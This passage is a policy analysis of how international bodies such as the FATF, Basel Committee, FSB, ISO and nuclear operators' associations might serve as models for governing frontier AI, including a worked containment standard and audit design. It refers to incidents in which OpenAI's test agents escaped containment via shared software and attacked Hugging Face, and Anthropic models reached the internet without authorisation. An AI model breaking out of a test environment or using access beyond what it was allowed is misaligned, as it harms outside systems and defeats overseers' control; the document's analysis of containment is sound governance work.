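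Morse calls this "unofficial market enforcement". In a talk published by UCLA, she explained that a listing harms local banks, firms and individuals, which makes it a political problem. They lobby their own government because they can't usefully lobby the FATF, which has not told the foreign banks to do anything. Her book describes this happening in Thailand and the Philippines. Thai airlines were in a similar position after ICAO criticised their regulator.

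Foreign banks have their own reasons to be careful. Their regulators can fine them heavily for handling criminal money, and the profit from a small country may not cover the cost of extra checks. Lagarda and Verastegui add that many banks sort countries by risk in automated systems, which they typically update only when the FATF publishes its list. A listing can therefore change how a bank treats a country without any manager deciding to punish it.

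The banks also have to trust the list. In 2019 the European Commission tried to publish its own list of countries with weak controls, but the EU's member governments rejected it. The FATF's procedure is more established, and it has grey-listed at least 18 official US allies, which makes its choices harder to dismiss as American policy.

### How much a listing costs

The best-known estimate is in Kida and Paetzold's *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper. It uses quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 for 81 mostly emerging or developing countries, 28 of which had been on the grey list. Capital also leaves countries for other reasons, such as higher American interest rates. To allow for this, the paper uses a statistical method called lasso to select, from 2,842 candidates, the control variables that best predicted either capital flows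 or the listing.

Kida and Paetzold found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.6 to 10.5 per cent. The figure is a share of quarterly GDP, so the drop is smaller than it may seem. For a country that produces $100 billion a year, or about $25 billion a quarter, inflows would fall by $1.9 billion a quarter. The estimate covers the period from three quarters before the listing to three quarters after it. With only one quarter on either side, it falls to 4.8 per cent. Listings made up only about 0.7 per cent of the observations.

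Lagarda and Verastegui, who work at the Inter-American Development Bank, found a smaller effect. They studied 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the grey list. They compared flows around a listing with what economic conditions would otherwise predict, and also looked for a sudden break on the date of publication. Inflows fell by between 1.3 and 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. Over a year, the total cost was about 1 per cent of GDP. Only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows returned after the country left the list, apparently because banks are slow to reopen correspondent accounts they have closed.

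Other researchers doubt that markets punish listed countries much. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, concluded that international banks had moved resources away from listed countries. Kida and Paetzold report that she found a fall of about 15 per cent in bank inflows, but only ten of the countries in her sample had been listed. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, question whether market pressure explains the FATF's influence. When the sample includes all 47 countries listed during the period, the estimated fall shrinks to 2.3 per cent and could easily be due to chance.

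The effect may be so weak because banks learn little from a warning about a whole country. They already have to consult dozens of official lists, which sometimes conflict, and they buy detailed reports on individual customers from specialist companies. But data on individual payments do suggest some effect. Collin, Cook and Soramaki, whose work Kida and Paetzold summarise, found that grey-listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad, although the number they sent did not change consistently.

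The evidence as a whole suggests that a listing moderately harms countries that depend on foreign banks and harms others much less. Lagarda and Verastegui found that inflows through banks fell by 2.1 per cent of quarterly GDP in emerging and developing economies and by 0.9 per cent in advanced ones. Countries that already have few links to the world's banks have little more to lose, and North Korea and Iran have been on the black list for years without complying.

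### Whether countries really change

Morse's main conclusion is that listing significantly increased the number of countries that made terrorist financing a crime. This is a real achievement for an organisation without a treaty, but passing a law is easier than getting banks to refuse profitable customers.

Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested banks around the world by approaching them as fictitious customers, with details that should have raised suspicions of money laundering or other financial crime. Banks were often willing to serve them, and those in the leading financial powers were among the worst offenders. Lagarda and Verastegui also cite Azinge-Egbiri and others, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance while damaging their economies.

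None of this shows whether the lists reduce money laundering. Zerden points out that Morse did not examine the question. Lagarda and Verastegui say their results do not answer it, and warn that some of the missing money may have moved to informal transfer systems or cryptocurrencies, which banks don't see. Counting new laws would be a similarly poor way to judge an AI body, because AI agents could still escape during tests in a country with perfect laws.

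It is also unclear why countries adopt the rules. Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*, distinguishes between governments that want to protect themselves from the harm of money laundering and governments responding to international pressure. The pressure may work even if a listing does little damage. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) describes businesses and civil-society groups warning their governments about the economic cost of a listing, and governments using the same warning to overcome opposition to new laws. These warnings may become less effective if listed countries find that little happens to them.

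Common rules can also have commercial benefits. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) found that countries with similar anti-money-laundering systems trade more with each other and invest more in each other. Causation may partly run the other way, since countries that already do a lot of business together have good reason to align their rules.

### Harm to people who have done nothing wrong

A bank that finds a group of customers too expensive to check may drop them all instead of assessing each one. This practice, known as de-risking, can cut off charities, money-transfer firms and their customers. Just Security reports that, after a grey-listing, donors such as the World Bank and commercial financial institutions often classify a whole country as high-risk and may suddenly slow or stop payments. Exporters can suffer too. According to *International Institutions and Spillover Effects*, about a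 third of all trade depends on bank finance.

Some governments have also misused the FATF's rules, which ask them to prevent terrorists from exploiting charities, as a pretext for restricting critics. *Weaponisation of the FATF Standards* (Reimer, 2024) aimed to turn scattered accounts of such abuses into research that campaigners and officials could use. ECNL (2026), a European organisation that works on the law affecting non-profit groups, has since gathered cases from Central Europe, the Western Balkans, Central Asia and other former Soviet states. They involve "foreign agent" laws and the repression of people abroad. According to Sanction Scanner, the FATF amended its recommendation on terrorist sanctions in June 2026 to protect humanitarian aid.

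AI rules could cause similar problems. A standard that required developers to watch for dangerous uses of their models would give an authoritarian government an excuse to ask what its opponents typed into them. A cloud company might stop serving all small AI firms in a listed country because checking each one cost too much. The FATF discovered many of these effects after its rules had spread, so an AI body should consult the people likely to be affected before it publishes its first list. Most countries that follow the FATF's rules are not FATF members, which makes complaints about these effects harder to raise.

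### The Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board

Two other financial bodies have influence without a treaty, and neither relies on naming countries that fall short of its standards. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision was set up in 1974 after the failure of Herstatt, a German bank, left foreign banks unpaid. Its members, which are central banks and bank regulators, agree on minimum standards, such as how much capital a bank must have to absorb losses, and apply them through national rules. The committee publishes assessments of how closely each member's rules follow the standards. Many countries outside the committee have adopted them too.

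The Basel Committee works because its members already have power over banks. A bank regulator can demand documents, restrict a bank's business or withdraw its licence. If a similar committee were set up for AI now, most of its members would be officials who lack such powers over developers and could not carry out what they agreed. Even in banking, agreement doesn't guarantee action. The committee completed its Basel III reforms in 2017, but seven years later the United States had not applied all of them.

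The G20 created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009, after the global financial crisis. It brings together finance ministries, central banks, regulators and bodies such as the Basel Committee to look for dangers that no single regulator would see. Each year it publishes a list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage to the world economy, and those banks must hold extra capital. A place on the list reflects a bank's importance and does not imply wrongdoing.

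A list of the most important AI developers could be useful. Governments could agree that any company on it should have outside testers and a round-the-clock contact for incidents. Listing companies by importance would avoid the argument over guilt that surrounds the FATF's lists, and a large developer would find it hard to claim that it did not belong on the list.

### Proposals for an AI version

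In 2023 Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board, modelled partly on the FSB, to help governments prevent and respond to crises caused by AI. The incidents of July 2026 are a good argument for such a board, because the companies and governments involved had no agreed place to compare what they knew.

Ho and colleagues cite the FATF as a precedent for their Governance Organization and suggest that such an organisation could work with faster-moving expert bodies. Urgent risks might first need a smaller group of countries with frontier developers or relevant expertise. The FATF grew this way, from 16 members to a worldwide network, but its founders controlled most major financial centres. A group without the United States would start with much less influence over AI.

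Unlike the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues, a grey list would not oblige members to restrict trade, so it would be easier to agree on but also much easier to ignore.

One difficulty is deciding whom to list. A list of countries, like certification, would have the least effect on the United States, where it would matter most. The FATF has had the same problem. In 2016 its assessors rated the United States non-compliant on identifying the real owners of companies, but the members did not grey-list it. The members suspended Russia in 2023, after its invasion of Ukraine, but have not put it on the black list.

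An AI body could list companies instead of countries. This would penalize the developer responsible without harming other firms in the same country. It would also give the developer a strong reason to sue or to lobby its government, so the grounds for listing would have to be simple facts that outsiders could check, such as a missed deadline for reporting an incident, rather than judgments such as "inadequate safety culture".

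### Who would play the banks' part

Four kinds of business could put pressure on a listed developer.

| Business | What it could do | Why it might act | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers | Refuse computing power | Legal liability; pressure from governments | They invest in developers or compete with them |
| Chip suppliers | Delay or refuse new chips | Conditions on export licences | Lost sales; chips already delivered still work |
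| Insurers | Raise prices or refuse cover | They pay for some of the damage | Little data on losses; rich developers can go without |
| Large customers | Buy from another developer | Risk to their own data and reputation | Switching is costly; the listed model may be the best |

Cloud providers look most like correspondent banks, because many developers can't train or run their models without them. But a cloud provider has more to lose from dropping a frontier developer than a bank has from dropping a small country, because the developer may be one of its largest customers. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Google also develops frontier models, which it can run in its own data centres. These companies would be unlikely to act on a list unless a government made them, and if one did act against a competitor, it would be hard to tell whether safety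 was the reason.

Chip suppliers have great power in theory because there are few of them, but a supplier with a long queue of buyers has no commercial need to examine what those buyers do. Export controls could force suppliers to check, but then the government would be imposing the penalty and the list would only provide the reason for it.

Insurers have a direct interest in preventing losses, and they could ask for evidence of containment before covering a developer. Their influence depends on the developer needing insurance. A legal requirement to carry it would create that need, but insurers would still have little experience to base prices on.

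Large customers are the most promising of the four. Several companies now sell models of similar ability, so a customer can often switch without giving up much. Banks, hospitals and government departments also answer to regulators or legislatures for the suppliers they use. A supervisor could ask a bank why it had given a listed developer's agents access to its accounts, and the bank would need a good answer. Banks could then do for AI roughly what they do for the FATF, also because their supervisors are watching them.

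Investors might also react. Developers that need outside money to pay for data centres are exposed in the same way as a country that needs foreign capital, and being put on a public list could raise the cost of that money just before a large share sale. A developer that funds its research from other profitable businesses would be much less exposed.

The list would also have to be updated quickly. The FATF's timetable suits national legal systems, which change slowly, but it is far too slow for frontier models. An AI body could still evaluate national regulators every few years, but list companies within weeks when they miss a deadline or refuse an agreed inspection. It should remove them just as quickly once they comply, because companies have less reason to cooperate if they stay listed afterwards.

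Listing the company would work better than listing a particular model. The prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was never on sale, so no customer could have stopped buying it. Customers could have stopped buying OpenAI's other models, but only if something that happened in a test had been enough reason for them to give up products that worked well.

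## Proposals for an intergovernmental standards body for frontier AI

A public list of developers that fall short would need a standard to judge them by. The organisations that already publish formal technical standards could help to write one, and so could an existing network of government institutes that test AI models. In 2026 political leaders, companies and scientists proposed going further. They broadly agree that someone should define how to test frontier models and report incidents, but they have not settled who could make a developer cooperate.

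### What ISO and IEC can do

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish voluntary standards on subjects from screw threads to information security. Their members are national standards organisations, one per country, and many of the experts who draft the standards work for companies. A joint subcommittee, SC 42, has dealt with AI since 2017. The United States and China both belong to it, and OpenAI takes part in its work, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*.

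At ISO, a working group drafts each standard, and the countries on the committee comment on successive versions. At the main vote, two-thirds of the committee's voting members must approve the text, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. The process usually takes about three years, so a standard written with one model in mind would appear long after the developer had replaced it. ISO can publish less formal specifications in about a year, but they reflect less consensus.

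The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in 2023. It requires organisations to assign responsibility for their AI systems, assess the risks, keep records and correct mistakes. Independent companies, not ISO, audit and certify organisations against it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists it among the standards that inform the company's approach to risk. But ISO/IEC 42001 concerns management and does not specify how to isolate a model, so a developer could comply with it and still run tests in an environment that is not properly isolated.

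The advantage of a formal standard is its legal standing. World Trade Organization rules generally require governments to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. If Australia wrote an ISO containment standard into its market-access law, other countries would find it harder to complain that Australia was merely protecting its own companies.

### What the institutes' network can do

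Nine countries and the European Union founded a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. The founders included the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, but not China. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Several institutes test the same model, sometimes in different languages, and try to find out why their results differ. The institutes can revise a test in weeks, and some of their staff have examined frontier models before release.

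The network has no treaty and no power to demand a model from a developer. Most of its members depend on developers' goodwill, although the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission legal powers to obtain information and evaluate models. Another government can also block access. The Trump administration barred American developers from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models until 11 October 2026, according to Channel NewsAsia. Britain is a close ally with one of the best-equipped institutes, so smaller members have little reason to expect better treatment.

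### The Finnish-Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published a joint appeal with 20 other leaders. Together they represented 20 countries and the European Commission, and the number of countries later rose to 32. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains separate requests to companies, governments and the United Nations:

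- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

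The wording is cautious. A government can agree to explore an institution without accepting that it should exist, and "enable verification" could mean developing inspection methods for others to use. Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, as Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports, but the text does not mention inspectors. Testing is "mandatory" only in the paragraph addressed to companies, which cannot impose a legal duty on themselves, and the leaders did not ask governments to require it by law.

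Their most original idea is for states to meet when AI reaches a capability threshold. Governments might agree, for example, to meet whenever a model could break into a well-defended network without human help, which would give them a reason to act before anyone suffered an attack. But the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an unreleased prototype, so a threshold would have helped only if OpenAI had been obliged to measure the prototype and report the result. Governments would still have to negotiate the thresholds, as Hindustan Times points out, and decide what to do once they met.

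### A coalition led by the United States

At the G7 summit in June, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind urged the United States to lead a coalition on AI. On the same day as the Finnish-Norwegian call, OpenAI set out its own version in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. The proposal amounts to a US-led forum where national AI institutes and other technical bodies would agree on common measurements.

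NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that the standards might include methods for measuring capabilities, human oversight of automated research, and common severity levels for incidents. OpenAI is particularly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research needed to build their successors. The forum would use existing networks that include India, Japan, Britain, Germany and South Korea.

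OpenAI argues that common standards would prevent conflicting national rules, help countries with less expertise, and solve collective-action problems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. The first two claims are reasonable, but the third is doubtful because OpenAI also says the standards would not automatically create licences, compulsory reviews before release or a need for official approval. Until governments legislated, a developer that held back a model after a bad result would still lose sales to rivals, though common measurements would make legislation easier.

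OpenAI went further in a separate policy statement in September, promising to advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. The forum would be a natural place to discuss this, though China would probably be reluctant to let a US-led group decide.

### At the Security Council

On 23 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the UN Security Council for agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common testing standards, stronger verification systems and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI said governments accountable to the public should help make the most important decisions. Before the meeting, an OpenAI executive said Altman would ask for benchmarks to measure AI capabilities and the companies' safeguards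 (The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*).

The American government did not want a global regulator. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said "You cannot govern technology you do not understand" and urged international bodies to share best practices that would build each country's own expertise (The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). He was right that most governments lack this expertise, but few countries could develop it alone, which is a good reason to strengthen the institutes' network. OpenAI's plan leaves enforcement to each country, which is the main reason it is much easier to reconcile with the American position than the Finnish-Norwegian call is.

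### The scientists' letter

The open letter of 13 October is narrower. Its 463 signatories from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want developers to contain "cyber-capable" models, which can attack computer systems. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes their main recommendations, which are addressed to developers, governments and experts. The signatories want developers to adopt strong containment immediately and to "air-gap" these models by default (separate them from all outside networks). They want governments and experts to help establish an international body to which developers must report containment failures.

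The scientists want developers to isolate their models without waiting for the new body. The body would set standards for when and how developers could safely give models more access than an air gap allows, such as an internet connection.

Yann LeCun, another prominent AI scientist, did not sign. He argues that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. The signatories partly agree, calling some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. If known methods could have prevented the break-ins, a written standard would be easier to draft and more useful. But the need for a separate international AI body would be less clear, because ISO and IEC already write computer security standards.

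Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested a broader body, an international "technology stability board" that would regulate the release of models as well as testing and incident reports, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, once chaired. Control over release would give the board much more power than any body in the table below.

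| | Finnish-Norwegian call | US-led forum, as OpenAI describes it | Scientists' letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Set standards, enable verification, convene states | Agree on measurements and incident reporting | Standardise containment, keep a registry of failures |
| Members | UN member states | National AI institutes and other technical bodies | Unspecified, but with advice from governments and experts |
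| Trigger for action | A model crosses a capability threshold | An incident reaches an agreed severity level | A model escapes containment |
| Access to models | "Sufficient" access for qualified evaluators | No automatic right to review a model before release | Independent oversight |
| Funding | Unspecified | Would draw on institutes that governments already fund | Unspecified |
| Legal basis | UN members would have to agree on one | Voluntary standards that governments could write into law | Unspecified |
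| Left undecided | The thresholds, and what states do when they meet | Who acts on a bad test result | Who makes developers report, and when reports become public |

### One standard, from draft to revision

If governments set up a body and asked it only for a rule that a developer must isolate a cyber-capable model during testing, almost every word of that rule would need a definition.

The requirement to "isolate" should prohibit any direct or indirect route to an outside system. Blocking direct internet access is not enough, because OpenAI's agents got out through shared software. The rule should also cover outside contractors, since a misunderstanding with one gave Anthropic's models internet access.

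"Cyber-capable" is harder to define, because a developer must decide whether to isolate a model before testing how well it can attack computers. One solution is to presume that a new model is cyber-capable if the developer's previous one was, until tests in isolation show otherwise.

The rule must also apply to models that the developer never intends to sell. OpenAI's framework covers its released models, but covers internal ones only in some cases. The Finnish-Norwegian call has a related gap. Its signatories want mandatory testing before deployment, but OpenAI's agents escaped during testing, so more tests without better containment could cause more incidents.

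The scientists' default would apply to deployment as well as testing. Most customers reach frontier models over the internet, and many of these models can find weaknesses in software, so an air gap would take existing products off the market if "cyber-capable" were defined broadly. It could also deprive defenders of useful tools. Clément Delangue told the Security Council that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions. A rule limited to development and testing would avoid most of this harm.

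The drafters could start from existing work such as Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which includes ten principles for managing AI agents. One is "least privilege", which in computer security means giving a program only the access its task requires.

To check that a test environment is sealed, a developer could hire specialists to try to break out and reach a harmless server outside, and set one of its own models the same task. If either succeeds, the environment has a fault. Even if both fail, the developer would have to repeat the test for each generation of models, because the next may be a better attacker. The institutes' network is well suited to designing such a test and comparing the results, and OpenAI's plan would encourage it to do so.

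**Audit.** An auditor would do better to examine how the developer has connected its computers, and to check that an alarm goes off when a model reaches an outside system, than to rely on a sample of test logs. Anthropic found unauthorised access in six of its 141,006 test runs. An auditor who read 1,000 of those logs at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing any of the six.

An auditor needs access to the developer's internal systems, but none of the proposals clearly provides it. The Finnish-Norwegian call asks for access to assess risks but does not specify whether this includes the test environment. OpenAI's standards would not in themselves require a review. The scientists want independent oversight but do not name anyone with the power to carry it out. National law could give a regulator that power, as Australia's might, but the international body would depend on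 such laws.

If an agent escapes anyway, the scientists' proposal is the most helpful because the developer would have to report the failure to the registry. OpenAI's severity levels could then distinguish a model that only opened an outside web page from one that broke into a company. The minor cases are worth collecting, since one of OpenAI's teams saw forbidden internet access in late May, well before the attack on Hugging Face.

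The scientists want reports to become public "eventually". Publishing a report immediately could show attackers a weakness that other developers had not yet fixed, but keeping it secret for years would protect the developer more than the public. Software researchers often give a supplier 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. The registry could use a similar deadline and warn other developers privately in the meantime. The registry would still need a government to penalise a developer that reported nothing.

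After the July incidents, the body would want to add a clause on shared software. On ISO's usual timetable, the new version might not appear until 2029. The body could instead keep the basic requirement in the standard and list the routes to check in a technical annex, which the institutes could update within weeks.

Relaxing the rule would be harder than tightening it. Developers would press for permission to connect models to the internet, because isolation makes some tests slower and less realistic. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* estimates that robust containment will probably take years, and expects AI capabilities to advance much faster than computer security. A body that relied on developers for technical knowledge might struggle to refuse them for that long.

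### One agency or several linked bodies

If a single agency wrote the standard and received incident reports, the staff who handled the reports would see where the standard was weak and could tell the drafters within days. Developers would have one place to send reports, and governments with few experts would have one place to ask for help. When several bodies share responsibility, each may assume that another is dealing with a problem.

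Writing standards, inspecting developers, responding to dangerous models and investigating accidents call for different people. Engineers from competing companies should help to write a containment standard, because they know how test environments work, but they should not read the results of a rival's inspection. Governments have to decide what happens when a model crosses a threshold, but diplomats have little to add on network settings. If the agency that wrote a standard also investigated accidents, it would have a reason to blame the developer instead of the standard. International aviation rules require accident investigators to be independent, partly because regulators' mistakes can contribute to accidents.

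*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop of experts, concluded that no single institution could lead the world to scientific agreement on those risks. Its contributors included Trager and Belfield, who have each proposed a new international agency. The argument is weaker for standards. Two conflicting scientific reports can both be informative, but two definitions of a containment failure would mostly create extra work and let developers choose the easier one. Several bodies can share the tasks only if they use the same definitions.

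One possible division would leave basic terms to ISO and IEC, and test methods to the institutes' network. A small office, the only new organisation needed, could run the incident registry, and the United Nations could convene governments when agreed thresholds are reached. China belongs to ISO and the UN but was not a founding member of the network, so it might reject a threshold based on tests it had no part in designing. The network could reduce this risk by inviting Chinese experts to join its technical work.

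These linked bodies would be a better starting point than a single agency, because most of them already exist and the United States belongs to them. But they would be a poor way to organise compulsory inspections, because developers are unlikely to open their test environments to several organisations with different secrecy rules. Governments that wanted inspections would therefore have a much stronger reason to create one agency with its own trained staff.

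### Gradual steps or a treaty

In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, politicians and others asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. According to *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* (Jackson, 2025), they suggested that countries draft the red lines, scientists publish standards for checking them, international forums endorse them, and governments eventually negotiate a binding treaty.

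The timetable was too optimistic. A year later, the signatories of the Finnish-Norwegian call were still asking UN members to explore creating an institution. The order of the steps still makes sense, because each is useful even if the next one fails. For example, a reliable containment test would help any developer that used it, even without a treaty.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes moving directly to a treaty. Governments would halt dangerous advances in AI until development could continue safely, but people could keep using current, safe applications. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips to check compliance.

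The case for gradual steps depends on how dangerous future systems will be. Testing standards make it safer to keep developing more capable models, but they do not stop anyone from building one that its developer cannot control. If such a system could cause human extinction, as the institute fears, better test environments would only delay the danger. Gradual steps also let governments claim progress while companies get used to weak rules, which they may then defend against stronger ones.

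The main obstacle is that the treaty needs both the United States and China. Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. Even willing governments would need an agreed way to measure dangerous capabilities and a tested way to check data centres. Negotiators could start before these were ready, but they could not finish a verifiable treaty without them.

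Governments can sometimes move quickly from a weak agreement to a binding one. In 1985 they signed a convention on the ozone layer that required little more than cooperation and research. Two years later they agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which set binding limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. They had growing evidence of the damage, and industry could develop substitutes. A frontier AI developer asked to stop has no comparable substitute to sell, so the ozone agreements are an encouraging precedent for starting with a weak agreement and adding binding limits later, but not for how quickly that could happen.

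The United States could take the first steps on AI without accepting a global regulator. It already belongs to the institutes' network and has discussed with China a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Participating governments could decide in advance what would lead to the next step, so that the process doesn't stop there. For example, they might promise to make reporting compulsory if a developer concealed a containment failure from the voluntary registry, which would give companies a reason to make the voluntary system work.

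The German organisation AlgorithmWatch objects to waiting for any global agreement. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argues that negotiations would take years while companies carried on as before, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He says the EU and the United States could already hold developers liable by enforcing European legislation and laws against hacking, with large fines or prison sentences for executives.

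Criminal prosecution may be harder than Spielkamp suggests, because hacking laws often require proof of intent and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face. A victim could more easily sue the developer for negligence. The court would then need to know what precautions a careful developer takes, and a published containment standard would give it a starting point, even if no government had made the standard compulsory.

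## Industry associations formed after accidents: nuclear operators and chemical makers

Companies can also set safety standards for one another without waiting for governments to agree. Two American industries did so after disasters that damaged the reputations of all their companies. Nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, and many people regard it as the best example of self-regulation. Chemical makers launched Responsible Care after a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people, but studies of its first decade found no sign that it reduced members' pollution. The contrast suggests what an association of AI developers would need to work.

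### How INPO works

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators misunderstood what was happening. A similar valve had stuck at a plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but the operators in Pennsylvania had not been told about it. The utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year, partly so that such warnings would reach all plant operators.

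INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. INPO's 22 members include every American nuclear utility. The members' chief executives sit on its board, and members' dues provide most of its budget of about $110 million a year.

A team visits each plant about every two years. Full reviews, usually by 18 to 25 experts, alternate with visits by smaller teams. The experts, some of them from other utilities, watch people work and see how control-room crews handle simulated emergencies. They compare what they find with detailed objectives that cover subjects such as maintenance and training and often go beyond federal rules. They tell the utility's chief executive the results and give the plant an overall grade from 1 to 5. They may also mention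 worries that are little more than intuition, so that the utility can look into them before anything goes wrong.

The utilities supply many of the reviewers. INPO expected to borrow about 650 utility employees for short assignments in 2025, and people on loan for 18 to 24 months make up about a third of its technical staff. The borrowed employees learn how other plants solve problems and bring the ideas back to their own plants.

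INPO and its members keep the reports on individual plants confidential because employees speak more frankly if their words will not end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Members also promise not to use the information to gain a competitive advantage. Chief executives still learn how they compare with one another. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session at an annual conference where INPO shows them a ranking from best to worst.

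If a utility does not deal with a serious problem, INPO's chief executive raises it with the utility's chief executive and then, if necessary, with its board. INPO can eventually suspend the utility's membership.

Poor results can also cost a utility money, because INPO gives its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the utilities' jointly owned insurer, and the grades affect what members pay. NEIL provides essentially all the property insurance for American nuclear utilities, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024), so a badly run plant can't easily find an insurer that hasn't read the reports. NEIL can also demand extra premiums of ten times the annual amount, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiary*, so each utility has a direct financial interest in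 the safety of the others' plants.

The NRC checks compliance with federal rules and can fine a utility or close its plant. It has traditionally been wary of telling utilities how to manage their staff, which INPO can do more freely. When INPO finds a violation, it asks the utility to report it, and makes sure the NRC knows if the utility does not. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), note that INPO had twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant. In one of those cases, the NRC ordered a shutdown.

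The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why INPO needs the regulator. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not change enough. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then issued a damning assessment of the company's management, and the two most senior executives left in 1988. INPO's criticism had much more effect once the company was losing money every day from the shutdown.

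### Why the utilities cared about each other's plants

Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), gave the best-known explanation of INPO's influence. A serious accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, so a well-run utility had good reason to pressure a badly run one. Germany's response to the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan supports this explanation. Germany permanently closed eight reactors within months and set dates for closing the rest, although German operators had no part in causing the accident.

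Rees considered INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. Unplanned shutdowns at American plants are much rarer than they were, and the typical plant can now deliver more than 93 per cent of its maximum output. But it is hard to say how much of this improvement is due to INPO. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and utilities make more money when their reactors run without interruption. Every utility joined INPO, so researchers have no non-members to compare with members.

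INPO describes its own results favourably but acknowledges some setbacks. Emergency reactor shutdowns increased in late 2023 and early 2024, after two years at record lows. INPO also says that its goal of halving the number of serious events from the 2021 level is proving difficult to meet.

### From Atlanta to Moscow

The Chernobyl explosion of April 1986 spread fallout across Europe and showed that an accident at one nuclear plant could harm operators in other countries too. In May 1989, operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO).

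The operators' governments would have struggled to agree on compulsory inspections of one another's reactors. The operators avoided that dispute by inviting fellow engineers to visit and keeping the findings private. Even in the Soviet Union, where the operator was part of the state, a visit by foreign engineers was easier to accept than an inspection by a foreign government.

WANO has regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, and an office in London. It brings together every company and country with a working commercial nuclear power plant, according to INPO's *Our Partners*. INPO runs the Atlanta centre, which serves plants in the United States, Canada, Mexico, Romania, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, and some in China (Gallier 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*).

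WANO was weaker than INPO in several ways. National regulators varied greatly in competence and independence, so WANO did not have the equivalent of the NRC behind it in every country. No single insurer covered all its members. Its full reviews were typically about six years apart and did not end with a grade, so chief executives could not easily tell which of their peers were doing badly.

Tokyo Electric, which owned the Fukushima plant, was a member of WANO. In 2008 the company calculated that a tsunami could far exceed the height the plant was able to withstand, but it did not strengthen the defences in time. WANO's reviewers concentrated on how well people operated a plant and did not systematically examine whether its design could survive such an event.

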